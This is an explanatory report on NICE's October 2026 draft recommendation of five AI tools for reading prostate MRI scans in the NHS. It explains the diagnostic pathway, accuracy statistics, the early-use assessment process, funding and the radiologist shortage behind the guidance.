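# NICE's October 2026 recommendation of five AI tools for detecting prostate cancer on NHS MRI scans

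## How does the NHS look for prostate cancer, and what is NICE?

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and technologies to use. On 23 October 2026, it published draft guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) software that helps radiologists find prostate cancer on MRI scans. Pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* reported that day that NICE had proposed that the NHS use five products for two years while it gathers evidence on them, and had said that two others need more research first. The guidance was still a draft on 2 December 2026, when Healthcare Today published *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer*.

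The prostate is a walnut-sized gland that sits below the bladder and makes part of the fluid in semen. Prostate cancer is the most commonly diagnosed cancer in England. NHS England's *Cancer Registration Statistics, England, 2023* puts the official count for that year at 58,137 new cases. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), which set the terms of its assessment, gives over 56,000 new cases and more than 10,000 deaths a year, with no year attached to either figure. NHS England counted 54,732 new cases in 2022, and the average of its 2022 and 2023 counts is 56,434, which may be the source of NICE's figure. Some published totals also use a faster set of records, whose counts change as hospital trusts send in more data, as NHS England's *Rapid Cancer Registration Data dashboards* explains.

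### From blood test to scan

Suppose a man of 71 asks his GP about prostate cancer. According to NICE's *Equality and health inequality impact assessment* (2026), diagnosis is most common between 70 and 74, and Black men have a higher risk than other men. The GP offers him a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes. Cancer can raise PSA levels, but so can an infection or the harmless enlargement that comes with age, so a high reading is a reason to investigate further, not a diagnosis. The GP may also feel the prostate with a finger through the rectum, but this examination is becoming less common, and the British Association of Urological Surgeons and the charity Prostate Cancer UK now discourage it.

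The PSA level that counts as raised depends on the man's age. If his level is above the threshold, the GP refers him urgently to hospital for suspected cancer. The NHS target is to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days of that referral.

At the hospital he has an MRI scan before anyone takes a tissue sample. Until fairly recently, men with a raised PSA went straight to biopsy, in which a doctor took samples from across the gland with a needle, without knowing where a tumour might be. NICE backed MRI as the first step in late 2018 and published the guideline containing that recommendation in May 2019. The recommendation applies to men whose cancer, if they have one, seems confined to the prostate, and who could have treatment intended to cure it. Cancer Research UK's *Specialist MRI scans recommended to help diagnose prostate cancer on NHS* (2018) described a study of 500 men in which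 one in four with an abnormal PSA test or rectal examination did not need a biopsy, because the scan showed nothing abnormal. For the others, the scan helped doctors to aim the needle.

Prostate MRI scans combine two or three kinds of image. T2-weighted images show the anatomy of the gland in detail. Diffusion-weighted images show how freely water moves through the tissue. Water moves less freely in tumours because their cells are packed tightly together. For the third kind, staff inject a contrast agent into a vein and take a rapid series of images as it passes through the prostate, because tumours tend to take it up early. A scan with all three kinds is called multiparametric MRI (mpMRI), and one without the contrast images is called biparametric MRI (bpMRI).

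NICE's guideline specifies mpMRI, but some centres use bpMRI, which needs no contrast injection and takes a shorter appointment. They can do this partly because the usual scoring system makes little use of the contrast images, mainly to settle borderline findings in the outer part of the gland.

### The report, the biopsy and the grade

NICE found that one radiologist usually reads the man's images and writes the report, which includes a score from 1 to 5 for how likely he is to have clinically significant cancer. Many radiologists use PI-RADS (the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System), which has set rules. The radiologist rates how each suspicious area looks on the different images. The rating depends mainly on the diffusion-weighted images for an area in the outer part of the gland, and on the T2-weighted images for one in the inner part. The highest-scoring area sets the score for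 the whole scan. The alternative is a Likert score, which also runs from 1 to 5 but records the radiologist's overall judgement, which can take into account information from outside the images, such as the PSA level. On both scales, 1 means that significant cancer is very unlikely, 3 means that the radiologist cannot tell whether it is likely, and 5 means that it is very likely.

Doctors usually offer a biopsy to men with a score of 3 or more. A urologist or specialist nurse takes the samples with a needle, either through the wall of the rectum or through the skin behind the scrotum. A man with a score of 1 or 2 can still choose a biopsy after discussing the risks and benefits. Scores of 3 are less clear-cut, and for these the European Association of Urology suggests that doctors also look at PSA density, which is the PSA level divided by the volume of the prostate. A large prostate makes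 more PSA even when it is healthy, so the same PSA level is more worrying in a man with a small prostate.

NHS England's timetable allows nine days from the GP's referral for the scan and any biopsy, then five more for the laboratory result. If the scan scored 3 or more but the biopsy finds no cancer, a team of specialists discusses whether to repeat the biopsy, because the needle may have missed a tumour.

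If there is cancer, a pathologist grades it by how far the cells have lost the pattern of normal prostate tissue. The older Gleason system gives each pattern in the sample a number, in practice from 3 to 5, and adds two of them. Grade Groups convert the result to a simpler scale from 1 to 5. Grade Group 1 is Gleason 3+3, Grade Group 2 is 3+4, and Grade Group 3 is 4+3, where more of the cancer has the worse pattern. A Gleason total of 8 is Grade Group 4, and a total of 9 or 10 is Grade Group 5.

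Doctors use the grade, the PSA level and the extent of the tumour to place the man in a risk category, which guides the choice of treatment. He may have surgery to remove the prostate, or radiotherapy. If the risk is low, he may instead go on active surveillance, which means having regular tests and starting treatment only if the cancer shows signs of progressing.

### Cancers that do not need finding

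Active surveillance exists because many prostate cancers grow so slowly that the man dies of something else first. For the same reason, studies of prostate MRI usually measure how well scans detect clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer likely to cause harm without treatment, rather than cancer of any kind. Researchers generally define clinically significant cancer as Grade Group 2 or higher, so Grade Group 1 counts as insignificant. This threshold is a convention, and a study that uses a different one will report different results for the same scans.

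Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused harm. Unlike in a false alarm, the cancer is real and the pathologist has identified it correctly. But the man gains nothing from knowing about it, and he may go through repeat biopsies, years of monitoring or an operation with lasting complications. Nobody can show that a particular man was overdiagnosed, because after treatment there is no way to learn what his cancer would have done. Overdiagnosis can be seen only in population figures, and even there it is hard to separate from other causes.

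In England, the age-adjusted rate of new prostate cancer diagnoses rose from 197 to 222 per 100,000 men between 2013 and 2023, while the death rate fell from 48 to 44, according to NHS England's *Cancer mortality* (2025). Earlier detection of dangerous cancers would produce this pattern, but so would better treatment combined with the detection of more harmless cancers.

The number of diagnoses also depends heavily on how many men come forward for a test. Diagnoses rose by 24% between 2021 and 2022, and the disease itself cannot have become that much more common in a year. NHS England's *Cancer incidence by NDRS cancer group* (2025) links the 2022 figure to a six-week awareness campaign, after which urgent referrals for suspected cancer reached a record. Some of the rise was probably a recovery from the pandemic.

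Survival figures also have to be read carefully. NICE points out that almost everyone diagnosed at the earliest stage lives at least five more years, compared with about 53% of those diagnosed at the latest stage. Early diagnosis surely explains part of this gap, since surgery and radiotherapy can cure a cancer that has not spread. But the early group also includes men who would have survived without a diagnosis because their cancers would never have harmed them.

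### How to measure a test

Most of the evidence on the AI tools consists of accuracy figures. The table below shows invented results for 100 men who had a scan and whose true condition is known.

| Score on the scan | Men with significant cancer | Men without significant cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 32 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 or 2 | 4 | 39 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. If scores of 3 or more are flagged, the scan catches 36 of the 40 men with significant cancer, a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 39 of 60, or 65%. The other 21 would be offered a biopsy they did not need.

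Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the cut-off. If only a score of 4 or 5 counts as a flag, specificity rises to 85% (51 of 60) and unneeded biopsies fall from 21 to 9. But sensitivity drops to 80%, because the scan misses eight significant cancers instead of four. A hospital can raise one figure by accepting a lower value for the other, so a claim that a tool has high sensitivity means little without its specificity.

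The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a test's performance across all cut-offs. To find it, a researcher plots sensitivity against the share of healthy men whom the test wrongly flags, with one point for each cut-off, then joins the points and measures the area below the line. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen man with significant cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen man without it, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The invented scans give 0.85. The AUC is useful for comparing two scoring methods, but a hospital uses only one cut-off, and two tools with the same AUC can perform differently at that cut-off.

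In a real study, the bottom row of the table is uncertain because most men with a score of 1 or 2 never have a biopsy. *Requirements for AI Development and Reporting for MRI Prostate Cancer Detection*, from the committee responsible for PI-RADS, counts a scan as truly negative only after at least two years of follow-up. A study with a looser rule may overlook some of the cancers a test missed, which makes the test look better than it is.

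The other complication is overdiagnosis. Of the 21 men who have an unneeded biopsy, some have no cancer and others have a Grade Group 1 cancer that the biopsy will reveal. Both groups count the same towards specificity, although only the second receives a cancer diagnosis. Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology at Queen Mary University of London, said more broadly in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan* that good performance at spotting or ruling out abnormalities is not yet evidence that patients do better.

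### What NICE does, and what it leaves to the regulator

NICE is a public body that writes guidance for the NHS in England. The other UK nations make their own arrangements, although they often draw on NICE's work. Wales, for example, has its own body for assessing health technologies, Health Technology Wales. Its *Guidance published on AI assisted tools for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2024) found too little evidence for routine use of AI in a related task, the review of prostate biopsies.

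The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), not NICE, oversees the rules on whether a company may sell a medical device. Software that helps to diagnose cancer counts as a medical device, and it needs a UKCA mark or the European CE mark before its maker can sell it in Great Britain. For devices at this level of risk, an independent body checks the maker's evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended. The rules for AI may change, since the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) contains recommendations for a new framework.

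A mark allows a hospital to buy the software, but it doesn't show that the software is worth buying. NICE considers whether the NHS should spend money on it, given what else the money could buy. For the prostate tools, NICE commissioned an outside group, the York Health Economics Consortium, to review the research. *Final protocol* (McCool, Varghese and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's plan to establish whether the tools are a clinically effective and cost-effective use of NHS resources, by comparing radiologists who have the software with radiologists who do not. An independent committee then weighs the findings and drafts recommendations, and NICE invites comments on the draft before it issues a final version.

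NICE normally wants substantial evidence before it recommends a technology for routine use, and new software rarely has it. For products without that evidence, NICE has a faster route called early-use assessment (formerly early value assessment). It is open to products that already have the regulatory approval they need and might meet a national need in the NHS. The committee can recommend a product conditionally for a fixed evidence-generation period, during which hospitals use it and collect data. NICE then reassesses the product for routine use.

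## What did NICE recommend in October 2026, and on what conditions?

In the draft of 23 October 2026, NICE's committee conditionally recommended five products: AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence (Pi) and QP-Prostate. NHS hospitals could use them for two years while their manufacturers gather evidence. The committee wants more research on two other products, hProstate and mdprostate, before the NHS pays for them out of its normal budget.

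The table shows who makes each product and whether the NHS was already using it in March 2026, when NICE published the scope of the assessment.

| Product | Company | In NHS use in March 2026 | Draft recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR | Siemens Healthineers | Yes | Use for two years |
| DeepHealth Prostate | DeepHealth | No | Use for two years |
| ProstatID | Bot Image | No | Use for two years |
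| Prostate Intelligence (Pi) | Lucida Medical | Yes | Use for two years |
| QP-Prostate | Quibim | Yes | Use for two years |
| hProstate | hevi AI | No | More research |
| mdprostate | mediaire | No | More research |

NICE's documents from March list DeepHealth's product under other names: Prostate Suite, Prostate Health and Quantib Prostate.

NICE recommended the tools for use during the two-year evidence-generation period, as Patient Safety Learning's *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE* (2026) reports. Healthcare Today wrote that NICE recommended them "following" the period, which would keep them out of hospitals until it ended. That is a mistake, since the companies are supposed to collect much of the evidence from hospitals that are using the software.

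NICE asked for more research on hProstate and mdprostate, a milder verdict than advising against their use. Under NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a committee can allow use while companies gather evidence, ask for more research, or advise the NHS not to use a product. It advises against a product that will not meet the need or will not be worth its cost, and none of the seven received that verdict. Hospitals can still use hProstate and mdprostate if the company, a research grant or another source outside the core NHS budget pays.

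### The committee's reasons

The committee concluded that the tools could make the reading of prostate scans more accurate and consistent, particularly in places without specialist expertise. It added that the NHS needs more evidence of how they perform in routine practice.

This is a modest finding, but the early-use rules do not require a stronger one. The committee has to judge whether a product has "plausible potential" to meet the NHS's need and to be worth its cost, and whether hospitals can manage the risks of using it before better evidence is available. It can consider the views of clinicians and patients as well as studies. It can also accept economic estimates that depend on larger assumptions than NICE would normally allow for a product in routine use.

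The committee should be more confident about value for money when early use would commit the NHS to large costs that it could not recover if it changed its mind. Software that a hospital rents by the year or pays for by the scan is easier to give up than a new scanner. But NICE noted in its scope that a company's bespoke software could tie a hospital to that supplier.

It is less clear why NICE recommended these five products and not the other two. Pharmaphorum reported that hProstate and mdprostate need more research, but gave no explanation. Earlier use in the NHS does not explain the difference, since hospitals were not using two of the recommended products, DeepHealth Prostate and ProstatID, in March either. Regulatory approval does not explain it, because both of the excluded products had CE marks.

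NICE's general rules may explain the difference. A committee asks for more research when it is too uncertain whether a product will meet the need or offer value for money. It assesses each product on its own evidence unless it decides that data from one can be used for another, so a good study of QP-Prostate does not automatically help mdprostate. A missing price can also count against a product because it leaves the cost-effectiveness uncertain.

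Missing information may also help explain the verdict on hProstate. NICE's scope has "No information" against its intended use, its intended users, how hospitals would install it and what might impair its performance. A company that does not answer NICE's questions stays in the assessment, but NICE's *Processes for developing guidance in the HealthTech programme* warns that the gap may affect the recommendation. hevi AI may have supplied more information after March. Missing information cannot explain the verdict on mdprostate, because NICE had all of these details for that tool.

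### Which patients and scans the draft covers

NICE recommends a product only for the uses in its scope. Here, the scope covers people with suspected prostate cancer that seems confined to the gland, who are having an MRI scan as their first investigation and have never had a prostate biopsy. The scan can be biparametric or multiparametric, and can take place in a specialist centre, a district general hospital or a community diagnostic centre.

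The 71-year-old man whose GP referred him with a raised PSA would be within the scope. If he had already had a biopsy two years ago that found no cancer, and his PSA had kept rising, his new scan would be outside the scope, even though a radiologist might find that scan just as hard to read.

The assessment also left out three other uses of prostate MRI: screening people without symptoms, monitoring a known low-risk cancer (active surveillance), and checking whether cancer has returned after treatment. NICE therefore made no finding on whether the software works for these uses, and a hospital that used it for them could not rely on this recommendation.

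Under the scope, radiologists use the software in addition to their own reading. They review the images with the software's results and make the final decision about the report. NICE also considered letting the software move suspicious scans up the queue so that a radiologist sees them sooner. A radiologist would still read the scans lower down, and the draft gives no support for letting software clear scans on its own.

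That limit also shaped the search for evidence. In the protocol for the York Health Economics Consortium's review, Holmes and colleagues said they would use studies comparing the software alone with a radiologist only if evidence on the two together was scarce.

### How an early-use assessment works

NICE selected the topic on 24 October 2025, about a year before the draft appeared. Its prioritisation board, which decides what NICE should assess, thought the technology could be useful in diagnosis. Work began in January 2026.

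The first stage is scoping, when NICE decides which questions the assessment will cover. It consults clinicians, patients and companies. For this assessment, it held a workshop on 16 March and published the final scope on 30 March. At the end of this stage, NICE also decides whether early use is the right kind of assessment. The alternatives are routine use, for products with enough evidence to justify widespread adoption, and existing use, for products already established in the NHS.

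NICE chose early use for three reasons. The NHS was making only limited use of the tools, they might meet a serious need, and clinical experts advised NICE that there was little robust prospective evidence from a range of settings relevant to the UK. A prospective study recruits patients first and then records what happens to them, whereas much research on medical AI runs the software on old scans. An assessment for routine use would probably have ended in a refusal or a long wait for better studies.

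For the outside assessment, the York group planned to search for studies published since 2020, favouring randomised trials, accuracy studies and prospective comparisons, and to build an economic model. To save time, one reviewer would screen the search results and a second would check a tenth of them. The group would discuss weaknesses in the main studies but would not formally assess their risk of bias, which the early-use process does not require. The committee therefore had a faster and less thorough review than it would expect for a product in routine use. Before the committee meets, companies have ten working days to point out factual errors in the assessors' report.

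Clinicians, patients and other experts can attend the committee's meeting and answer its questions, but they leave before it decides. The committee must also list the uncertainties that matter most for a later decision and consider whether companies can realistically resolve them. The draft allows two years for this, while NICE normally allows up to three.

NICE then publishes the draft for consultation. Registered stakeholders have 15 working days from receiving the draft to comment, and the public has the same deadline. They can dispute the committee's reasoning but usually cannot submit new studies at this point. If the comments would not change the recommendations, the committee's chair can decide not to hold another meeting. If they lead to a substantial revision, NICE may consult again.

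Once NICE has approved a final version, stakeholders have 21 days to challenge it, in a step called resolution. They can object only that NICE broke its own published process or that the guidance contains a factual error. Disagreeing with how NICE interpreted a study is not grounds for a challenge, so if hevi AI or mediaire thinks the committee judged its evidence too harshly, it would need to argue this during the consultation.

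Six months after publication, NICE checks that each company has started to generate evidence. At 12 months it can ask for a summary of progress, and from then on it expects a yearly report on the data. NICE can withdraw a recommendation at any time, for example if there is a serious safety concern, or if a company is not collecting evidence or its evidence will not answer the main questions.

A product that completes the process goes back to NICE for a decision on routine use. According to NICE (2025), a company can ask for this decision earlier if it thinks it has enough evidence. NICE may still wait for the other companies in the group, and expects most reassessments to follow the full period.

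### The timetable

NICE published the draft more than ten weeks later than planned. The provisional schedule included a committee meeting on 15 July 2026, a consultation from 11 August to 1 September, a second meeting on 16 September if necessary, and final guidance on 12 November.

The November date could then no longer be met. The 15 working days for comments, counted from 23 October, ended on 13 November. Stakeholders may have received the draft up to a week before the public, but their comments would still have been due on about 6 November, with the 21 days for challenges to follow. Healthcare Today was still calling the guidance a draft on 2 December, which is consistent with this timetable.

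The original schedule left about ten weeks between the end of the consultation and the final guidance. With the same interval now, NICE would publish in the second half of January 2027. It could publish sooner if the comments raise few substantive issues, or later if the committee has to meet again. Its decisions on all seven products can change until the final guidance is published.

The delay also moves back the end of the evidence-generation period, because NICE starts its monitoring and counts the time allowed for evidence from the publication of the final guidance. The two years would therefore end around the start of 2029, and a decision on routine use would come later, after the reassessment.

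### Whether hospitals must use the tools, and who pays

Hospitals may use the five products but do not have to. The early-use rules describe a product with a conditional recommendation as "an option". According to a consultation version of NICE's manual, such a product can be used "if needed" during the evidence-generation period, whereas a product with a full recommendation should be routinely available across the NHS.

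Pharmaphorum reported that hospitals can use the five tools "with NHS funding", meaning that they can pay for the software from core NHS funding, the money they already have for ordinary care. This does not mean that the NHS has set aside extra money or that hospitals must buy the tools. In a 2025 paper for its board, NICE described its guidance on health technology as having "no associated funding requirement". A hospital that wants one of the tools has to find the money in its own budget, so AI may be used to read scans in some areas but not others.

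The NHS may organise some of the buying centrally. Stotles' *AI used with MRI for the diagnosis of prostate cancer* carries a notice inviting suppliers to help shape an NHS commercial strategy for this software. This is an early step. The notice lists the budget as "yet to be defined" and includes a warning not to treat its contract dates as plans.

NICE makes the companies responsible for arranging separate funding to gather the evidence, and for finding suitable NHS hospitals to take part. Hospital staff would presumably still spend some time on this, but NICE asks the companies to keep the burden small, for example by using information that hospitals already record.

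The permission is also conditional, because under the early-use rules the NHS should use a product during the period only if someone is generating the evidence that NICE has asked for. This appears to apply even to hospitals that bought AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, Prostate Intelligence or QP-Prostate before the assessment began. NICE's wording leaves unclear whether, once the guidance is final, these hospitals would have to help collect the data or could rely on the companies' studies elsewhere.

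The NHS's obligation to fund the tools could change after the two years. NICE can carry out the reassessment as a technology appraisal, the kind of guidance it has mostly used for medicines. If an appraisal recommends a product, the NHS in England normally has to fund it.

### Reactions to the draft

Amy Rylance, director of health services, equity and improvement at the charity Prostate Cancer UK, told Healthcare Today that AI could be a "game changer" for radiologists, because it could free up their time and improve the detection of dangerous cancers. She called the draft "a big step forward for men with prostate cancer", who could now get a faster and more accurate diagnosis. She also said that a quicker all-clear would spare men without cancer some anxiety.

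Part of this goes further than the committee, which found that the tools might improve accuracy. Pharmaphorum reported that all five must still demonstrate their accuracy in real-world settings and their effect on waiting times. Some press coverage also went further than the evidence. National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use* (2026) called the draft a "major diagnostic boost" in its full headline.

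NICE's own staff described the tools more cautiously. Anastasia Chalkidou, who directs its HealthTech programme, compared them to "a second pair of eyes" and said they could help identify people whose scans need priority. Adrian Hayter, a GP and NICE's chief medical officer, stressed that the tools would support radiologists, not replace them.

Prabhakar Rajan, the urologist at Queen Mary University of London who warned against confusing good performance on scans with better outcomes for patients, told the Science Media Centre that the evidence "remains limited" and that this is why NICE has tied the use of the tools to further research. He wants that research to establish whether the tools reliably find significant cancers, reduce unnecessary biopsies and overdiagnosis, and work equally well across patient groups and hospitals. He also argued that researchers should evaluate AI as part of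 the whole route from referral to treatment. For instance, a tool that saves several minutes on reading a scan may do little for a patient who then waits weeks for a biopsy.

Rajan declared several commercial interests. He is a founder and director of the company healthXY. Antev and Medtronic have paid him for consultancy or advisory work, and Janssen-Cilag, part of Johnson & Johnson, has paid him speaker fees. Medtronic, Janssen-Cilag, Angiodynamics, EDAP TMS and HC 21 Healthcare have given him educational support. None of these companies makes any of the seven products NICE assessed.

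## Why does the NHS want help with reading prostate scans?

NICE identified two main problems that the software might ease. Hospitals have too few radiologists for the number of scans, and radiologists differ in how accurately and consistently they read them. A tool could help with one but not the other. For example, software that prompts a radiologist to look again at a doubtful area might make the report more accurate but slower to write.

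### More scans than radiologists can read

The move to MRI before biopsy gave radiology departments more work just as more men were coming forward for PSA tests. Many men used to be diagnosed without an MRI scan. Now a radiologist has to report on a scan even if it shows nothing and the man doesn't have a biopsy.

Radiologists have to fit prostate scans in among every other kind of scan. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* received replies from every NHS radiology department in the UK. It found that the number of complex scans, mainly CT and MRI, grew by an average of 5.9% a year between 2020 and 2025, while the number of consultant radiologists grew by 3.9%. In the most recent year, complex scans grew by about 9% and consultant numbers by 4.3%. The College complains that the NHS often adds scans to its guidelines without working out who will read them.

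The College estimates that the UK is short of 2,313 full-time consultants, a shortfall of 32%. In England the shortfall is 33%, ranging from 22% in London to 43% in the North East. If current trends continue, the UK shortfall will reach 40% by 2030, partly because a fifth of consultants are likely to retire by then. The College represents radiologists and campaigns for more posts, so it is not a neutral judge of how many the NHS needs. But the growth figures, which do not depend on its judgement, also suggest a shortage.

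The College bases its 32% shortfall on what staff could do within their contracted hours, and hospitals pay extra to have the remaining scans read. Departments report about 66% of their MRI scans in contracted hours, pay their own staff overtime for another 11%, and send 24% to outside companies. In 2025 the NHS across the UK spent £362 million on overtime, outside companies and temporary staff to report scans of all kinds, enough to pay for about 3,000 full-time consultants. Some of that money buys extra hours from NHS consultants, roughly three in ten of whom also work part-time for the outside companies. Outsourcing also creates work, such as double-checking the reports that come back, which concerns 90% of the doctors who run radiology departments.

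### How long patients wait

The 28-day target is called the Faster Diagnosis Standard, and since April 2026 the NHS has had to meet it for 80% of patients instead of 75%. NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Times, June 2026* (2026) reports that the NHS met it for 79.0% of patients in June. The NHS fell below 80% again in August, according to EconoTimes' *England's Cancer Diagnoses Excluding Two Skin Cancer Types Hit a Record* (2026).

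The overall figure makes diagnosis look faster than it is for people with cancer, because more than nine in ten of the patients it covers turn out not to have the disease, and ruling cancer out is quicker than diagnosing it. Gunn and Lowes (2025) drew attention to this in *Just half of urgently referred cancer patients are being diagnosed on time*. The table shows the results for the two groups separately, from NHS England's *FDS Activity and Performance by End Reason and Suspected Tumour, November 2025* (2026).

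| Suspected cancer | Told within 28 days, if they had cancer | Told within 28 days, if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 70.0% | 80.7% |
| Breast | 68.6% | 88.3% |
| Lung | 59.4% | 87.3% |
| Lower gastrointestinal | 56.0% | 68.1% |
| Gynaecological | 37.0% | 69.4% |
| Urological, except testicular | 32.4% | 71.8% |

The urological figures include kidney and bladder cancer as well as prostate cancer. Only 1,264 of the 3,896 people with cancer in these figures learned they had it within 28 days.

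The November result is slightly better than the 29% NICE cited for October 2021 to June 2024, but the improvement may not last. NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Time Statistics* (2025) describes a steady fall from around 40% in 2021 to 28.6% in July 2025, and the recovery of a few points came only four months later. Many patients wait well beyond the target. In Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway*, 54.6% of people diagnosed after a urological referral in spring 2024 had waited more than six weeks.

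These figures don't show how much of the wait is for a radiologist to read the scan. A man with prostate cancer also waits for the scan, the biopsy, the laboratory and an appointment to hear the result. NICE describes reporting times as variable and sometimes lengthy, without giving a number of days. The Royal College of Radiologists counted more than a million scans and X-rays in 2024/25 that took over 28 days to report, nearly half a million of them complex, but most had nothing to do with the prostate, and hospitals probably read urgent cancer scans sooner. It also found that 22% of patients in 2025 waited more than six weeks for a scan, against a target of 1%, and software that analyses finished images cannot shorten that wait.

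### Why the order of reading matters

UK radiologists usually read prostate scans in the order they arrive, because nobody knows which ones look suspicious until someone opens them. A clear scan often ends the process once it is reported, but a man whose scan scores 5 has to wait for the report before the hospital can book a biopsy, and the laboratory then needs time to examine the samples. A day lost in the queue is therefore more likely to push him past 28 days than a man with a clear scan.

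Suppose 50 scans are waiting, 20 of them suspicious, and radiologists can read ten a day. If they read the scans in order of arrival, and the suspicious ones are spread evenly through the pile, suspicious and other scans both wait three days on average. If software could move the 20 suspicious scans to the front, radiologists would finish them in two days, with an average wait of a day and a half. The other 30 would wait four days on average. The average over all 50 would still be three days, because the radiologists would be reading no faster.

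Reordering therefore means that some men's scans are read sooner and others' later. This is worthwhile if the software sorts well, because most of the men who wait longer would not need a biopsy. But a man whose cancer the software misses would wait longer than he does now, because his scan would move towards the back of the queue. The order hardly matters in a department that clears its scans every day.

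### Will screening add to the load?

Men in England currently have a PSA test when they ask for one or a doctor suggests it. A national screening programme would invite men to be tested, which could greatly increase the number of scans.

In March 2026 the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers in all four UK nations, concluded that screening all men for prostate cancer with PSA tests was "likely to cause more harm than good", according to STV News' *Prostate cancer screening only for 'few thousand' high-risk men*. It backed screening only for men who carry a variant of the BRCA2 gene and have a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer. They would have a PSA test every two years between the ages of 45 and 61. The committee's November 2025 draft had also included men with BRCA1 variants. By 2 June 2026 the government had accepted the final recommendation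 for England, and it expects to start screening in 2027, according to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening* (2026).

Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, warned in Healthcare Management's *Draft recommendations on prostate cancer screening issued* that targeted screening would increase demand for MRI. He was commenting on the wider draft. The final version should have little direct effect on demand, because it covers a few thousand men across the UK, who will be tested every other year and will need a scan only if the result is worrying. By comparison, over 21,000 people in England received a result after an urgent urological referral in November 2025 alone.

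A larger screening programme remains possible. The government is paying researchers in Sheffield to keep the UK National Screening Committee's economic model up to date for three more years (*The UK NSC's prostate cancer screening model will remain open*, 2026). They may add evidence on newer blood tests and results from a large screening trial called TRANSFORM, particularly results for Black men. Some doctors have criticised the present policy. Frank Chinegwundoh, a urologist at Barts Health, said he was "deeply disappointed", above all for Black men, who have twice the risk (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to final recommendation from the UK National Screening Committee*). If the committee extended screening to Black men, departments already short of readers would have more scans to read.

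### How far radiologists disagree

The case for MRI rests largely on PROMIS, a British study that Ahmed, El-Shater Bosaily and colleagues published in 2017 as *Diagnostic accuracy of multi-parametric MRI and TRUS biopsy in prostate cancer*. They gave 576 men an MRI scan, then the standard biopsy of the time and a much more thorough one that sampled the whole gland at 5 mm intervals. Because every man had the thorough biopsy whatever his scan showed, the researchers could count the cancers that MRI missed, which is not possible in most studies.

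In the PROMIS study, MRI had a sensitivity of 93%, compared with 48% for the standard biopsy. Its specificity was only 41%, so it flagged more than half of the men who did not have significant cancer. PROMIS defined significant cancer as Gleason 4+3 or above, or at least 6 mm of cancer in a single sample, rather than using the usual threshold of Grade Group 2. The results strongly supported scanning first and sparing some men a biopsy. But because so many scans without significant cancer look suspicious, a great deal depends on the judgement of whoever reads them.

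Even specialists disagree on that judgement. *Interobserver Reproducibility of the PI-RADS Version 2 Lexicon* (2016), by Rosenkrantz, Ginocchio and colleagues, tested how closely six experienced prostate radiologists from different hospitals agreed when scoring the same scans. It used kappa, a statistic that is 0 when readers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.55 for judging whether an area deserved a score of 4 or more. Researchers usually call that moderate agreement. A training session partway through the study did not improve agreement.

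Results also differ between hospitals. Westphalen, McCulloch and colleagues (2020) collected results from 26 centres in *Variability of the Positive Predictive Value of PI-RADS for Prostate MRI*. On average, a biopsy found significant cancer in 35% of the areas that radiologists had scored 3 or higher, but the figure varied widely between centres. Some of that variation comes from differences in patients and from biopsies that miss the target, which can make a correct report look like a false alarm, rather than from how radiologists read the scans.

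NICE links accuracy to the radiologist's expertise and notes a shortage of specialists in urological imaging, though it does not quantify the effect. The shortage is probably worst outside the big centres. The Royal College of Radiologists found a 43% shortfall of consultants in small acute hospitals, compared with 30% in teaching hospitals. Small hospitals also rely most on temporary consultants, about a third of whom are generalists, compared with 4% of permanent consultants. A man scanned in such a hospital is presumably less likely to have a prostate specialist read his images. One radiologist usually reads each scan, so a reading that a second radiologist would have disputed may go unchallenged.

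Disagreements between radiologists matter most around a score of 3, the score for inconclusive scans. Scores of 4 and 5 both lead to a biopsy, but if one radiologist would give a scan 2 and another would give it 3, the man's next step may depend on which of them reads it.

According to NICE, some clinicians may overstate the risk when they are uncertain, to make sure that a biopsy happens. In the first section's invented results for 100 men, 39 of the 60 men without significant cancer avoided a biopsy with a cut-off of 3. If a more cautious radiologist raised the scores of ten of those 39 men to 3, unneeded biopsies would rise from 21 to 31 and specificity would fall from 65% to 48%. The extra biopsies would bring no benefit unless the radiologist also caught some of the four missed cancers.

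The wording of the radiologist's report can also cause errors. Hospitals differ in how they describe the position of a suspicious area and how much detail they include. Even when a radiologist spots a tumour correctly, an unclear report can leave the person taking the biopsy unsure where to aim, and they may miss it.

### More radiologists, shorter scans or AI?

The NHS could address the shortage by employing more radiologists, but training takes almost six years on average, so someone who starts now will not be a consultant until about 2032. There are plenty of applicants, with about 11 people competing for each first-year training post in 2025. Economic modelling commissioned by the Royal College of Radiologists suggests that 10% more training places would close half the shortfall and save £100 million after ten years, assuming that productivity also rises by 1.9% a year, in line with NHS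 England's target.

Some of the shortage could end sooner if hospitals lifted their recruitment freezes. In 2025, 38% of radiology departments had one, twice the share in 2024, usually because the hospital was short of money. One head of department told the Royal College of Radiologists that their trust had made cancer performance a priority but did not understand that it needed to recruit the radiologists who report the scans and do the biopsies. A hospital that cannot afford to fill a post may also struggle to pay for software. Extra staff would help more with clearing the queue than with making scan readings consistent, unless some specialised in the prostate.

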